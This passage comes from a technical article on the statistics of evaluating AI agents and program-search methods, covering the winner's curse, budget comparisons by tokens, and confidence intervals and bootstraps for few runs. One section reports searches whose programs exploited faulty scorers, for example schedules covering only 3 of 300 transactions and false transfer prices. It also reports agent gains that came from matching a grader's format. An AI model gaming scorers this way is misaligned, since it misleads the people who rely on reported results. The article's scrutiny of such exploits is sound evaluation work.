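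The probability of improvement also does not measure how large a difference is. A value of 0.9 can come from a one-point lead that hardly varies or from a twenty-point lead that varies a lot. In the invented benchmark, the difference between two single runs has run noise of 6.6 points, so a true lead of three points would give a probability of improvement of about 0.68, and a true lead of eight points would give about 0.89.

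The 0.49 figure comes from repeated evaluations of scaffolds that the searches had already chosen. A new ShinkaEvolve search would produce a different scaffold, and the ten evaluations do not capture that variation.

### Evaluation cascades

Evaluating every candidate ten times takes many attempts, and most candidates are not worth it. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, which scores every candidate with a few evaluations and then re-evaluates only the most promising ones. With 50 scaffolds and 30 questions, three evaluations per question take 4,500 attempts. Re-evaluating the top ten scaffolds ten times per question adds 3,000. The total is 7,500 attempts, half as many as evaluating every scaffold ten times per question.

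If the final choice uses only the second round, the winner's score is also less inflated. Ten evaluations leave a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the best of ten equally good finalists would score about two points too high instead of five. A published score therefore still needs a third, fresh evaluation. Like sequential halving, a cascade can eliminate the best candidate in the first round through bad luck.

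To choose among finalists, Gideoni and colleagues extend the probability of improvement to a probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every rival. With the cascade and this rule, random sampling found a scaffold that outperformed every scaffold from the searches that lacked both. This scaffold performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search.

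### Choosing the final solution in machine-learning competitions

The same problem appears when an agent chooses which of its solutions to submit. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested agents on 22 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent has 24 hours to write and improve solutions. It scores each by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the available data and tests on the rest, and submits the one with the highest validation score. Hidden test data then determine whether the submission earns a medal.

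If the agents had submitted the solution with the highest test score among those they had already produced in each attempt, the share of attempts winning a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Agents can't choose this way in practice because they don't have the hidden test answers, and this method would also favor solutions that scored well on the test data by luck. The increase is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could gain.

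Most of the loss occurred at the final choice. If test scores had guided both the search and the final choice, the tree search would have gained 9.4 points and the evolutionary search 12.4. Using test scores only for the final choice was enough to close both gaps. For the two greedy searches, which always extend the best solution so far, the gaps were 15 and 16.6 points, and using test scores only for the final choice closed more than 60% of each.

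Toledo and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, in which the search adapts its solutions to the validation data. A follow-up, *AIRA_2* (2026), attributes the decline in test performance during long searches to noise, such as lucky data splits. When its agents scored all solutions with the same hidden procedure, the decline disappeared. Choosing the final solution on unseen data, rather than on data the search had used, then made little difference. These results favour noise over overfitting as the explanation and suggest that better evaluation can recover some of the loss without changing the search.

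Toledo and colleagues ran each agent 20 times per competition with one model and 10 times with another. Even 20 runs were too few to separate their closest results. With the same prompts for drafting and improving code, tree search won medals in 47.7% of attempts and greedy search in 45.5%. Under the beta approximation, 20 runs on each of 22 competitions leave run noise of about 1.7 points in each score and 2.4 points in the difference, which is more than the 2.2-point lead. The prompts had a larger effect than the choice of search method, since replacing an older set with this one raised greedy search from 39.8% to 45.5%.

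The paper's appendix on variance shows how easily rankings can change with only a few runs. It recommends at least 10 runs per competition, preferably 20, and recommends 22 competitions with 10 runs each over 75 with three. That makes sense for finding out which competitions an agent is good at, but 75 competitions with three runs each is the better design for estimating the average over a wider population of tasks, because it covers more than three times as many tasks with almost the same number of runs.

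The ranking also depended on when the search stopped. Greedy and tree search performed clearly differently after three hours, but all the agents performed similarly after ten. In a separate 90-hour experiment, the two searches improved together until about hour 50. Tree search then got worse, while greedy search rose to about 53% before it declined too.

### One search or the best of forty

A larger budget allows longer searches or more of them. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied both options with three evolutionary strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five optimisation tasks. They ran each strategy on each task 40 times, with 200 iterations per search. They call each independent search a seed, though no training is involved. They used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any number of searches and iterations.

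One of the tasks, Cloudcast, is to plan how to send data to many places at the lowest transfer cost.

| Strategy | Average of one search | Best of forty |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |

The scores are in thousandths, and higher is better. EvoX moves from last to first, for two possible reasons that need separating.

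First, the columns measure different things. Suppose one strategy always scores 1.5, and another scores 1.0 nine times in ten and 1.8 otherwise. The second averages 1.08, but the best of forty searches will almost certainly score 1.8. Both rankings are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a user will run one search or forty.

Second, the right-hand column is much less certain than the left. For k searches, the calculation averages the best score over every set of k from the 40 in the logs. The highest-scoring search appears in k/40 of those sets, or a quarter of them when k is 10. When k is 40, there is only one set, so the "expected" best is the highest score observed. If a search that good occurs once in forty, a new batch of forty would contain one only 64% of the time. Estimating the best of forty reliably requires logs from many more than forty searches.

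Oved and colleagues also estimate how often a smaller budget gives a different ranking from the full budget of forty searches. That probability is zero at the full budget because the ranking is compared with itself, so it does not show whether repeating the forty searches would give the same ranking.

The best way to divide a budget also differed between methods. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with four searches of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 searches of 22 iterations each. A comparison that uses the same division for both methods can therefore favour either one. Choosing the best division after seeing all the results also means picking the highest score, so the winning division needs to be confirmed with new searches.

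The search budget also affects rankings outside code evolution. In tests by Ugadiarov and colleagues, ReSCALE overtook the AlphaZero-style search only at the larger budgets.

### What a proposal costs

Papers on evolutionary search usually measure the budget in proposals, meaning candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens each proposal used. It covered the same three strategies and five tasks as the first study, again with 40 searches of 200 iterations. A proposal took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and on one task AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many per proposal as another strategy.

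An independent sample, in which the model writes a program from the task description alone, took 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. An evolutionary proposal took about six times as many because its prompt contains the current program and part of the archive of earlier ones, both of which grow during the search. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals and samples therefore gives evolution about six times the token budget.

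The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, so 1.00 means a tie. Each range covers the three strategies and excludes programs that exploited the scoring.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (placing points in a triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
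| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal tokens, evolution leads by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and strategy, and sampling is slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on Heilbronn, evolution leads by 23 to 28%.

Comparing the methods at equal token use instead of equal numbers of programs lowered the average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's only from 1.09 to 1.07, despite a sixfold difference in token use. Evolution's lead was already 5% or less in 11 of the 15 cases at equal numbers of programs. Extra samples added little because sampling had largely stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the best score by less than 0.5% on three tasks, 1.4% on Heilbronn and 3.6% on Cloudcast.

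Even a small percentage difference can matter. In mathematics, a search may aim only for a tiny improvement on a known bound. Evolution's lead might also have grown, because it was still improving when the comparison ended. The pool of 8,000 samples per task ran out after about a fifth of evolution's logged budget. However, evolution's figures use the best number of parallel searches at each budget, which the study picked after seeing the results, and this favors evolution.

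The results also depend on the model. A second model gave a similar pattern on the two mathematical tasks. With a third model, evolution led by 53 to 59% on Cloudcast at equal tokens, and its average ratio on the three systems tasks was 1.30. The study therefore strongly supports counting tokens, but gives weaker support to the view that evolution is rarely worth the tokens it uses.

### A fivefold lead from a faulty scorer

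AdaEvolve had a much larger lead on transaction scheduling before Oved and colleagues checked the programs. Its best program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. The score rewards finishing quickly, and the scorer never checked that the schedule was complete. Comparing the methods at equal token budgets did not reduce the lead, because the search had found the exploit early, with few tokens. Counting only complete schedules reduced the ratio to 1.02.

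The more searches a comparison includes, the more likely it is that one of them finds such a program. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, two of AdaEvolve's 40 searches on this task exploited the scorer. At that rate, a set of three searches would include an exploit about 14% of the time. An exploit sets the best score when it appears, and it can also distort the average. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per search, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploits scored the full 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 searches averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

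EvoX's first place on Cloudcast may have a similar weakness. In the token study, EvoX's top program on Cloudcast gave a false transfer price. Removing that program lowered EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05, the same as AdaEvolve's.

Faulty scoring can also produce gains that look too large to be luck. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, examined methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, skills, notes or scaffold while the model stays fixed. For each of 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains above three points, they gave the original agent the one added instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain. This recovered a median of 90% of the gain, typically by matching an answer format that the grader required. After they repaired the grading, the median gain from the full methods fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. More runs would not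 have exposed the problem, because the exploit works every time.

### What three rounds can establish

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. All the agents used the same model, code editor and test procedure. Each agent ran three times on every task (the paper calls these runs "rounds"), with 100 experiments per run. The score is the improvement over a starting solution, as a share of the full range of the task's measure. The last column shows the run noise of each average, calculated here from the spread between rounds on each task.

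| Agent | Type of search | Mean improvement | Standard error from run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | tree search | 0.193 | 0.013 |
| Autoresearch | greedy | 0.192 | 0.010 |
| AIDE | tree search | 0.178 | 0.012 |
| OpenEvolve | evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.010 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | separate chains of attempts | 0.132 | 0.003 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.010 |

The tree search, the most complex agent, leads greedy search, the simplest, by 0.001. The standard error of that difference is about 0.017, so the data are compatible with a true lead of 0.03 for either agent. Greedy search is therefore competitive, but the result doesn't establish that the two are equally good. On a continual-learning task, the tree search averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339 between rounds. A change of one standard error in its score on that task would move its overall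 average by 0.011, eleven times its lead.

Three rounds give stronger evidence for some differences further down the ranking. The top two agents are about 0.06 ahead of the bottom two, or at least 3.5 standard errors. Autoresearch leads OpenEvolve by 0.041, or about three standard errors. AIDE's position is unclear because it is less than one standard error behind Autoresearch and less than two ahead of OpenEvolve. Comparing all 15 pairs of agents also requires stricter thresholds than a single comparison.

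Those standard errors cover only these 18 tasks. Two of them, continual learning and a test of privacy, account for about 70% of the tree search's lead over each of the bottom two agents. A different set of tasks could easily shrink that lead. The score also replaces negative improvements with zero, which favours erratic agents. An agent whose results scatter evenly around the starting solution with a standard deviation of 0.05 will average 0.02 without being any better than the starting solution.

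Zou and colleagues then designed a seventh agent, which starts with greedy search and branches out when progress stalls. It scored 0.208, higher than the other six. But they designed it after studying results on the same 18 tasks, and its lead of 0.015 is about one standard error of the difference between earlier agents, so it needs to be tested on new tasks.

Three rounds are enough to rank agents when the gaps between them are large. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times each on tasks about making programs faster. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, with average scores of 35.8%, 29.7% and 11.8%. The third- and fourth-placed agents, 0.6 points apart on average, swapped places between rounds. For any single pair, a consistent order is weak evidence that one agent is better, because two equally good agents would finish in the same order in all three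 rounds one time in four.

AIRA's last place is also a reason for caution when comparing results across studies. AIRA is based on the agent by Toledo and colleagues, whose tree search had the highest medal rate in their own tests with the same model. The FML-bench version has a different code editor and a limit of 100 experiments instead of 24 hours.

### The baseline a search has to beat

A search should outperform independent sampling that uses the same number of tokens and the same selector to choose the final answer. Suppose a tree search uses 400,000 tokens per task and one ordinary attempt uses 40,000, so the baseline is ten independent attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of the ten succeeds 65% of the time. If the selector picks a successful attempt in 70% of those cases, the baseline solves 46% of tasks. A search that solves 44% would do much better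 than a single attempt at 10%, but no better than independent sampling with the same number of tokens.

The search and the baseline have to use the same selector, because much of a search's advantage can come from its selector. If the search can run tests on its solutions and the baseline picks one at random, the comparison largely measures the value of the tests. The prompts should match too. ShinkaEvolve found a certain circle packing in three of three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one of three with a plain prompt. Six runs are too few to measure that difference, but Gideoni and colleagues also found that the same hints made both of their simple methods worse.

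In a comparison on nine mathematical problems, all methods used plain prompts and had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A slightly richer baseline, which shows the model a few random earlier programs that ran successfully, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could change in a repeat. In ten Kaggle competitions, independent sampling matched or beat the specialised agent AIDE in only two, while the richer baseline did so in six. Independent sampling is therefore a serious baseline, but a search method can beat it.

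Whether two searches have equal budgets also depends on which resource is limited. FML-bench gives every agent 100 experiments, but the leading tree search used 1.43 million tokens per run and the greedy agent used 1.74 million. In the mathematical problems, independent sampling took one to three hours because its attempts could run in parallel, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. There are still few direct comparisons between types of search at equal budgets. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) leaves a comparison of tree and evolutionary search at matched budgets to future work.

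### Accounting for training

A trained policy has a large cost before its first task and a small one for each task afterwards. A search on a fixed model has no training cost but pays for its rollouts every time. If training costs T, the search costs s per task and the policy costs a per task, then their total costs are equal after

T / (s − a) tasks.

Suppose training takes 16,000 rollouts, the number that Koyluoglu's runs used in updates. The search then uses 50 rollouts per task, and the trained policy uses one. Their totals, including training, are equal after about 327 tasks. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, the policy would need 16,050 rollouts and the search 2,500, but over 10,000 tasks the search would need about 19 times as many as the policy. Adding the 303,760 rollouts that Koyluoglu's method used to sort its problems by difficulty moves the break-even point to about 6,500 tasks. These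 figures leave out the compute used to update the weights, which would move the break-even point higher still.

No single total is right for every user, so a paper can report training compute and compute per task separately and let readers calculate the total for their own number of tasks. If the search uses 50 rollouts and the trained policy uses one, the paper can also compare them at equal run-time compute by letting the policy make 50 attempts and using the search's selector to choose among them.

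Counting rollouts is misleading when training itself uses trees, because branches share their beginnings. *R²-Searcher* (2026) calculates that if branches start at evenly spread points along a rollout of D steps, each new branch adds an average of (D − 1)/(2D) of a full rollout, or 45% when D is 10. Counting generated tokens avoids this problem because the shared steps are counted only once.

### How far the evidence carries over

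Most of this evidence comes from searches for programs, where an evaluator can give each candidate a numerical score and the search keeps the best one. An agent that repairs software or answers research questions often gets only a pass or a fail at the end, and it may not have access to the real test while it works. The winner's curse still applies to such agents, since it depends only on choosing among noisy scores. It may even be worse for them, because running an agent again can turn a pass into a fail, whereas a circle-packing program gets the same score every time it is run.

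Experiments by Zeng and colleagues give some direct evidence for other agents. They repeated each of seven improvement methods at least eight times and simulated results tables with one run per method. On Terminal-Bench, the best of four methods came first in 33% of these tables, compared with 25% for a random guess. On three less noisy benchmarks, the best method came first in 51 to 73% of tables.

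They also wrote 100 candidate skills, which are short instructions for the agent, and tested each one 16 times on ten command-line tasks. Choosing the best skill for each task appeared to raise the success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. About nine of those 12.6 points would have appeared even if all the skills had been equally good, which leaves a real improvement of about three points. In a related test, choosing between two skills from one rollout each picked the better one 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

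The sixfold cost of a proposal is the figure least likely to carry over to agents. It comes from prompts that contain an archive of earlier programs, which an independent sample does not need. In an agent's tree search, a new branch can reuse the steps before it, so it may cost less than a fresh attempt. An evaluator comparing agents therefore has to measure the tokens used by both branches and fresh attempts.

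## Confidence intervals from few runs

After running each method, an evaluator has a score and usually calculates a 95% confidence interval to show how far chance could have moved it. If the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Statisticians call this percentage the coverage. Coverage is a property of the procedure, but *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people often read it as the probability that the true value lies in the one interval they have.

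The definition of the true value depends on what would change if the experiment were repeated. Search solved 22 of the 50 tasks in the invented benchmark, or 44%. If a repeat would use the same 50 tasks, only the run noise of 4.7 points matters. The interval is then 44% plus or minus 9 points, and it applies only to these tasks. If a repeat would use 50 new tasks of the same kind, task noise also counts, and the interval widens to plus or minus about 14 points. Most claims about agents need the wider interval. For the trained policy, neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

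### Where the normal formula fails

The familiar interval for a success rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of independent attempts. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve. For search, it gives 30% to 58%.

The standard error is computed from the observed success rate, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0% after three failures in three rollouts, or at 100% after three successes. If the true rate is 30%, one of these two outcomes occurs 37% of the time, so the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. The formula can also give impossible values, such as an interval from −2% to 6% for one success in 50 attempts.

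*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for agents that operate phone apps. With three rollouts per configuration (a task with particular data and a particular starting screen), the normal interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time. The simulated rates are based on real evaluations, in which agents never succeeded on about 68% of configurations and always succeeded on 32%. Intervals therefore shrink to a point very often in this simulation, and would do so less often for an agent with middling success rates.

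Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They advise against using this interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, though they deliberately set no exact threshold.

### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

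The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error differently. For each candidate rate p, the evaluator uses the standard error that p would produce, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. The lowest and highest rates that remain are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

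For search, p̂ is 0.44 and z²/n is 0.077. The middle of the interval is (0.44 + 0.038)/1.077 = 0.444, and the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0729/1.077 = 0.133. The interval therefore runs from 31% to 58%. For the policy, which solved 18 tasks, the interval runs from 24% to 50%.

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is usually wider than necessary.

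A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate is before seeing the data. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures), and the 95% interval contains its middle 95%. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

| Successes | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
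|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 50 | 30% to 58% | 31% to 58% | 30% to 59% | 31% to 58% |
| 18 of 50 | 23% to 49% | 24% to 50% | 23% to 51% | 24% to 50% |
| 1 of 50 | −2% to 6% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 11% | 0% to 10% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% | 0% to 71% | 1% to 60% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because the simulation draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. The Wilson interval also did well without that advantage.

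*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply. Arawjo simulates evaluations with 15 to 100 items and also favours the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score, but disagrees about comparing two methods on the same items. For those comparisons, a simpler interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

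For scores in the middle of the range, their warning seems too strong. In a simulation in Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), with 200 questions, five runs each and a true accuracy of 70%, the normal interval contained the true accuracy 94.7% of the time. In the 50-task example, the normal interval differs from the Wilson interval by about one point. But the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate and also works near 0% and 100%, so there is little reason to use the normal formula for pass-or-fail scores.

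### Overlapping intervals

The intervals for search (31% to 58%) and the policy (24% to 50%) overlap for most of their length, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the methods is statistically significant. Suppose two independent scores each have a standard error of 7 points. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 2 × 1.96 × 7 = 27 points apart. But the difference between the scores has a standard error of 7 × √2 = 9.9 points, so a lead of about 1.96 × 9.9 = 19 points is enough to rule out a difference of zero at the 95% level.

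*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. This rule rarely gives false alarms, but it misses many real differences. When two methods are equally good and have equal standard errors, it declares a difference about 0.6% of the time instead of the usual 5%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) advises calculating an interval for the difference itself. Search's eight-point lead is well short of the 19-point threshold, but unlike an interval for the paired difference, that threshold doesn't account for both methods having attempted the same tasks.

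### Averages over a few runs

If the evaluator runs a method m times on the whole benchmark, the m scores have a mean and a standard deviation s. The t interval is

mean ± t × s/√m.

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger than 1.96 because s is a rough estimate when there are few runs. The last column uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents.

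| Runs | t | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width if s = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 | 1.1 points |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval, mostly because t falls. Many papers report the mean plus or minus one standard error, s/√m, which readers can mistake for a 95% interval. With three runs and normally distributed scores, that range contains the true mean only 58% of the time. Using 1.96 standard errors raises this to 81%.

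Because every run uses the same tasks, the t interval applies only to those tasks. If each score comes from a separately trained model, the interval also accounts for variation between trainings.

### Standard errors of zero

*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions. Its main table gives each agent's mean and standard error over three runs, combining published leaderboard results with the paper's own experiments. Five entries have a standard error of 0.0.

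| Agent and measure | Result (%) | Competitions in each run |
|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent, valid submission | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 40 |
| AIDE, better than the median competitor | 48.0 ± 0.0 | 36 |
| MARS, valid submission | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 74 |
| MARS, bronze medal | 9.3 ± 0.0 | 7 |
| MARS+, valid submission | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 75 |

A standard error of zero means only that all three runs had the same count. If two runs agree and the third differs by one competition, the standard error is 0.4 points. Identical counts are unsurprising near 100%, where there is little room to vary, but elsewhere they can be luck. If the count has a standard deviation of two or three competitions, three runs match about 1 to 2% of the time, so one or two chance matches are likely among the table's 78 entries.

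Identical counts can also come from different results. MARS won seven bronze medals in each run, but not necessarily in the same seven competitions. The "± 0.0" also excludes task noise. If AIDE had beaten the median in 36 of 75 competitions in a single run, the Wilson interval for its rate of beating the median in competitions of this kind would be 37% to 59%. Two more runs would narrow that interval somewhat, but its width would stay well above zero.

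Pooling estimates across several agents gives a steadier measure of run noise. For the share of competitions with any medal, the seven configurations that Chen and colleagues ran themselves have standard errors from 0.4 to 2.5 points. A separate t interval for each would have a half-width between about 2 and 11 points. If run noise is similar for all seven, the pooled standard error is 1.7 points with 14 degrees of freedom, which gives each score a half-width of about 3.6 points. MARS's 56.0% is then clearly higher than AIRA-dojo's 37.8% with the same model, at least on these competitions.

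### Many runs are not many tasks

Suppose the evaluator runs search ten times on each of the 50 tasks, and 220 of the 500 attempts succeed. The Wilson formula applied to 500 attempts gives an interval of 40% to 48%. This is far too narrow for a claim about new tasks, because the formula treats all the attempts as independent. If search can never solve a certain task, its ten failures there are evidence about only one task.

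The formula for tree leaves that share a beginning also applies to repeated runs of a task. With N tasks, k runs of each and an intraclass correlation of ρ, it becomes

effective number of attempts = Nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 500 attempts are equivalent to 91 independent attempts, and the Wilson interval is roughly 34% to 54%. Adding more runs cannot raise the effective number of attempts above N/ρ, which is 100 here.

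The pooled interval has the wrong width both for claims about the tested problems alone and for claims about problems of that kind in general. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested language models on 99 coding problems with five runs each. For claims about such problems in general, the pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been. For claims about those 99 problems alone, it was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it treated fixed differences in difficulty between problems as random variation between runs. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared a prompt and a game, and intervals that accounted for this grouping were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored it.

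### Resampling tasks, then runs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing one. For 50 tasks with ten runs each, the version with two levels works as follows:

1. Draw 50 tasks from the 50 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, draw ten of its ten runs, again with replacement.
3. Average the 500 outcomes.
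4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times, sort the averages and remove the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the interval.

*GraSP* (2026), which compares agent methods over three runs, draws runs first and then tasks within each run. This order can understate task noise if each run gets its own draw of tasks, because an unusually easy draw in one run can cancel a hard draw in another. In the actual experiment, all three runs face the same tasks.

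There is some disagreement about whether step 2, resampling runs, is necessary. In Indeed's simulation with 200 questions and five runs each, resampling only questions and keeping all their runs gave 95.2% coverage. Resampling runs as well gave 98.9% coverage and intervals 31% wider, because each question's average already contains run noise and the second step adds some of it again. But the simulation had an intraclass correlation of only 0.025. At 0.5, which is closer to the values for agents, the same reasoning implies that the intervals would be only about 6% too wide with five runs.

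D'Oro and colleagues concluded that every level must be resampled. Resampling only rollouts gave 17% coverage, adding configurations raised it to 56%, and adding scenarios (task templates) raised it to 95%. This shows that leaving out scenarios makes coverage far too low. But because they added levels from the bottom up, they didn't test whether it would be enough to resample only scenarios and keep all the configurations and rollouts within each one. They also treated the 15 apps as fixed, so their intervals don't apply to new apps.

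### Three seeds or a handful of tasks

A bootstrap cannot add variation that is missing from the data. If an evaluator resamples the scores from three training seeds, one resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the lowest score drawn three times, and the highest score is equally likely to be drawn three times. Both probabilities exceed 2.5%, so the "95%" interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are distributed symmetrically around their true mean, all three fall on the same side of it one time in four, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

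Agarwal and colleagues studied the problem in deep reinforcement learning, where most published results on a benchmark of 26 Atari games used three or five runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each and drew smaller samples from those runs. The algorithm DER appeared to be better than OTR, although the published scores had suggested the opposite.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends a stratified bootstrap, which keeps the games fixed and resamples runs separately within each game. Its intervals were good with ten runs but too narrow with three. One reason is that resampling k runs reproduces only (k − 1)/k of the variance of their average. With three runs, this makes the interval 18% too narrow and, for an average over many tasks, lowers coverage from 95% to about 89%.

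Their method benefits from many separate training runs, which most LLM training lacks. An Atari agent normally trains on one game, so three runs on each of 26 games give 78 separate training runs. A language model trained three times and tested on 50 tasks gives only three. The evaluator therefore has to resample each training run as a whole, so the confidence interval again depends on only three seeds.

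The t interval at least shows how little information a few runs provide. In *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation*, an agent trained on pass-or-fail rewards succeeded on 36% of tasks with one seed, while its output degenerated with another. The 95% interval from three seeds ran from −13% to 65%. A negative success rate is impossible, and results that include a collapse are unlikely to be normally distributed, as the t interval assumes. Still, the interval is wide enough to show that three seeds reveal little about this training recipe.

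Ten runs aren't always enough for an accurate confidence interval. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), four kinds of interval calculated from ten runs missed the true mean, and a bootstrap interval needed about 20 runs to be accurate.

Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable when there are few tasks. Arawjo found most versions too narrow and advises against bootstrapping with fewer than 100 items. If a method fails every task, every resample also scores zero, so the interval shrinks to a point, as the normal interval does. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an invented case to the data, which some resamples then include. When each task has one pass-or-fail result, the Wilson interval is simpler.

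### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model assumes that the success probabilities of different tasks come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution together with the individual probabilities. This approach, called partial pooling, moves each task's estimate towards the overall average, especially if the task has few runs.

Suppose the average success rate is 44% and the tasks' success probabilities follow a Beta(0.44, 0.56) distribution, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5. The estimated success probability is then 0.44/4 = 11% instead of 0% for a task with no successes in three runs, and 3.44/4 = 86% instead of 100% for a task with three. A full analysis also estimates the distribution from the data, and its interval for the overall rate includes the uncertainty in that estimate.

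*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), which introduces a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends hierarchical Bayesian models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per group. Such a model can include levels for LLMs, subject areas or repeated runs, so one analysis separates several sources of variation.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compared simple intervals, a bootstrap over individual items, a bootstrap over whole groups, and hierarchical models. It varied the amount of data from an agent benchmark and estimated how much reasoning affected performance. The hierarchical model's estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the group bootstrap's.

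Stable estimates are an advantage when runs are expensive, but they aren't necessarily accurate. A strong prior keeps estimates stable even if the prior is wrong. Simulations can check accuracy because the true value is known. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model with groups had the right coverage for grouped questions at every sample size. But they generated the data from the same model they fitted, which is the most favourable test possible for that model.

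*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. The bootstrap interval for the difference between two models, from −5.9 to 1.0 points, includes zero although the models differ. The paper treats this as a wrong conclusion of no difference, but an interval that includes zero is only inconclusive. The paper's hierarchical model reduces the influence of the small task by using prior information about performance, so its advantage depends on that information being right.

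With three training seeds, the prior matters even more, because three results give little information about how much training runs vary. An evaluator can check the prior's influence by refitting the model with a prior that allows twice as much variation between training runs. If the interval changes substantially, much of its apparent precision comes from the prior, and only more training runs can provide the missing evidence.

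## Comparing two methods on the same tasks

Search and the policy attempted the same 50 tasks, but the intervals for their separate scores don't account for this. A task that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so a benchmark that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both scores but changes the difference between them much less. A paired analysis therefore uses the difference on each task.

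### The variance of a difference

Let A and B be the two methods' scores on a randomly drawn task, with means a and b. The variance of A − B is the average of ((A − a) − (B − b))². Multiplying out the square gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

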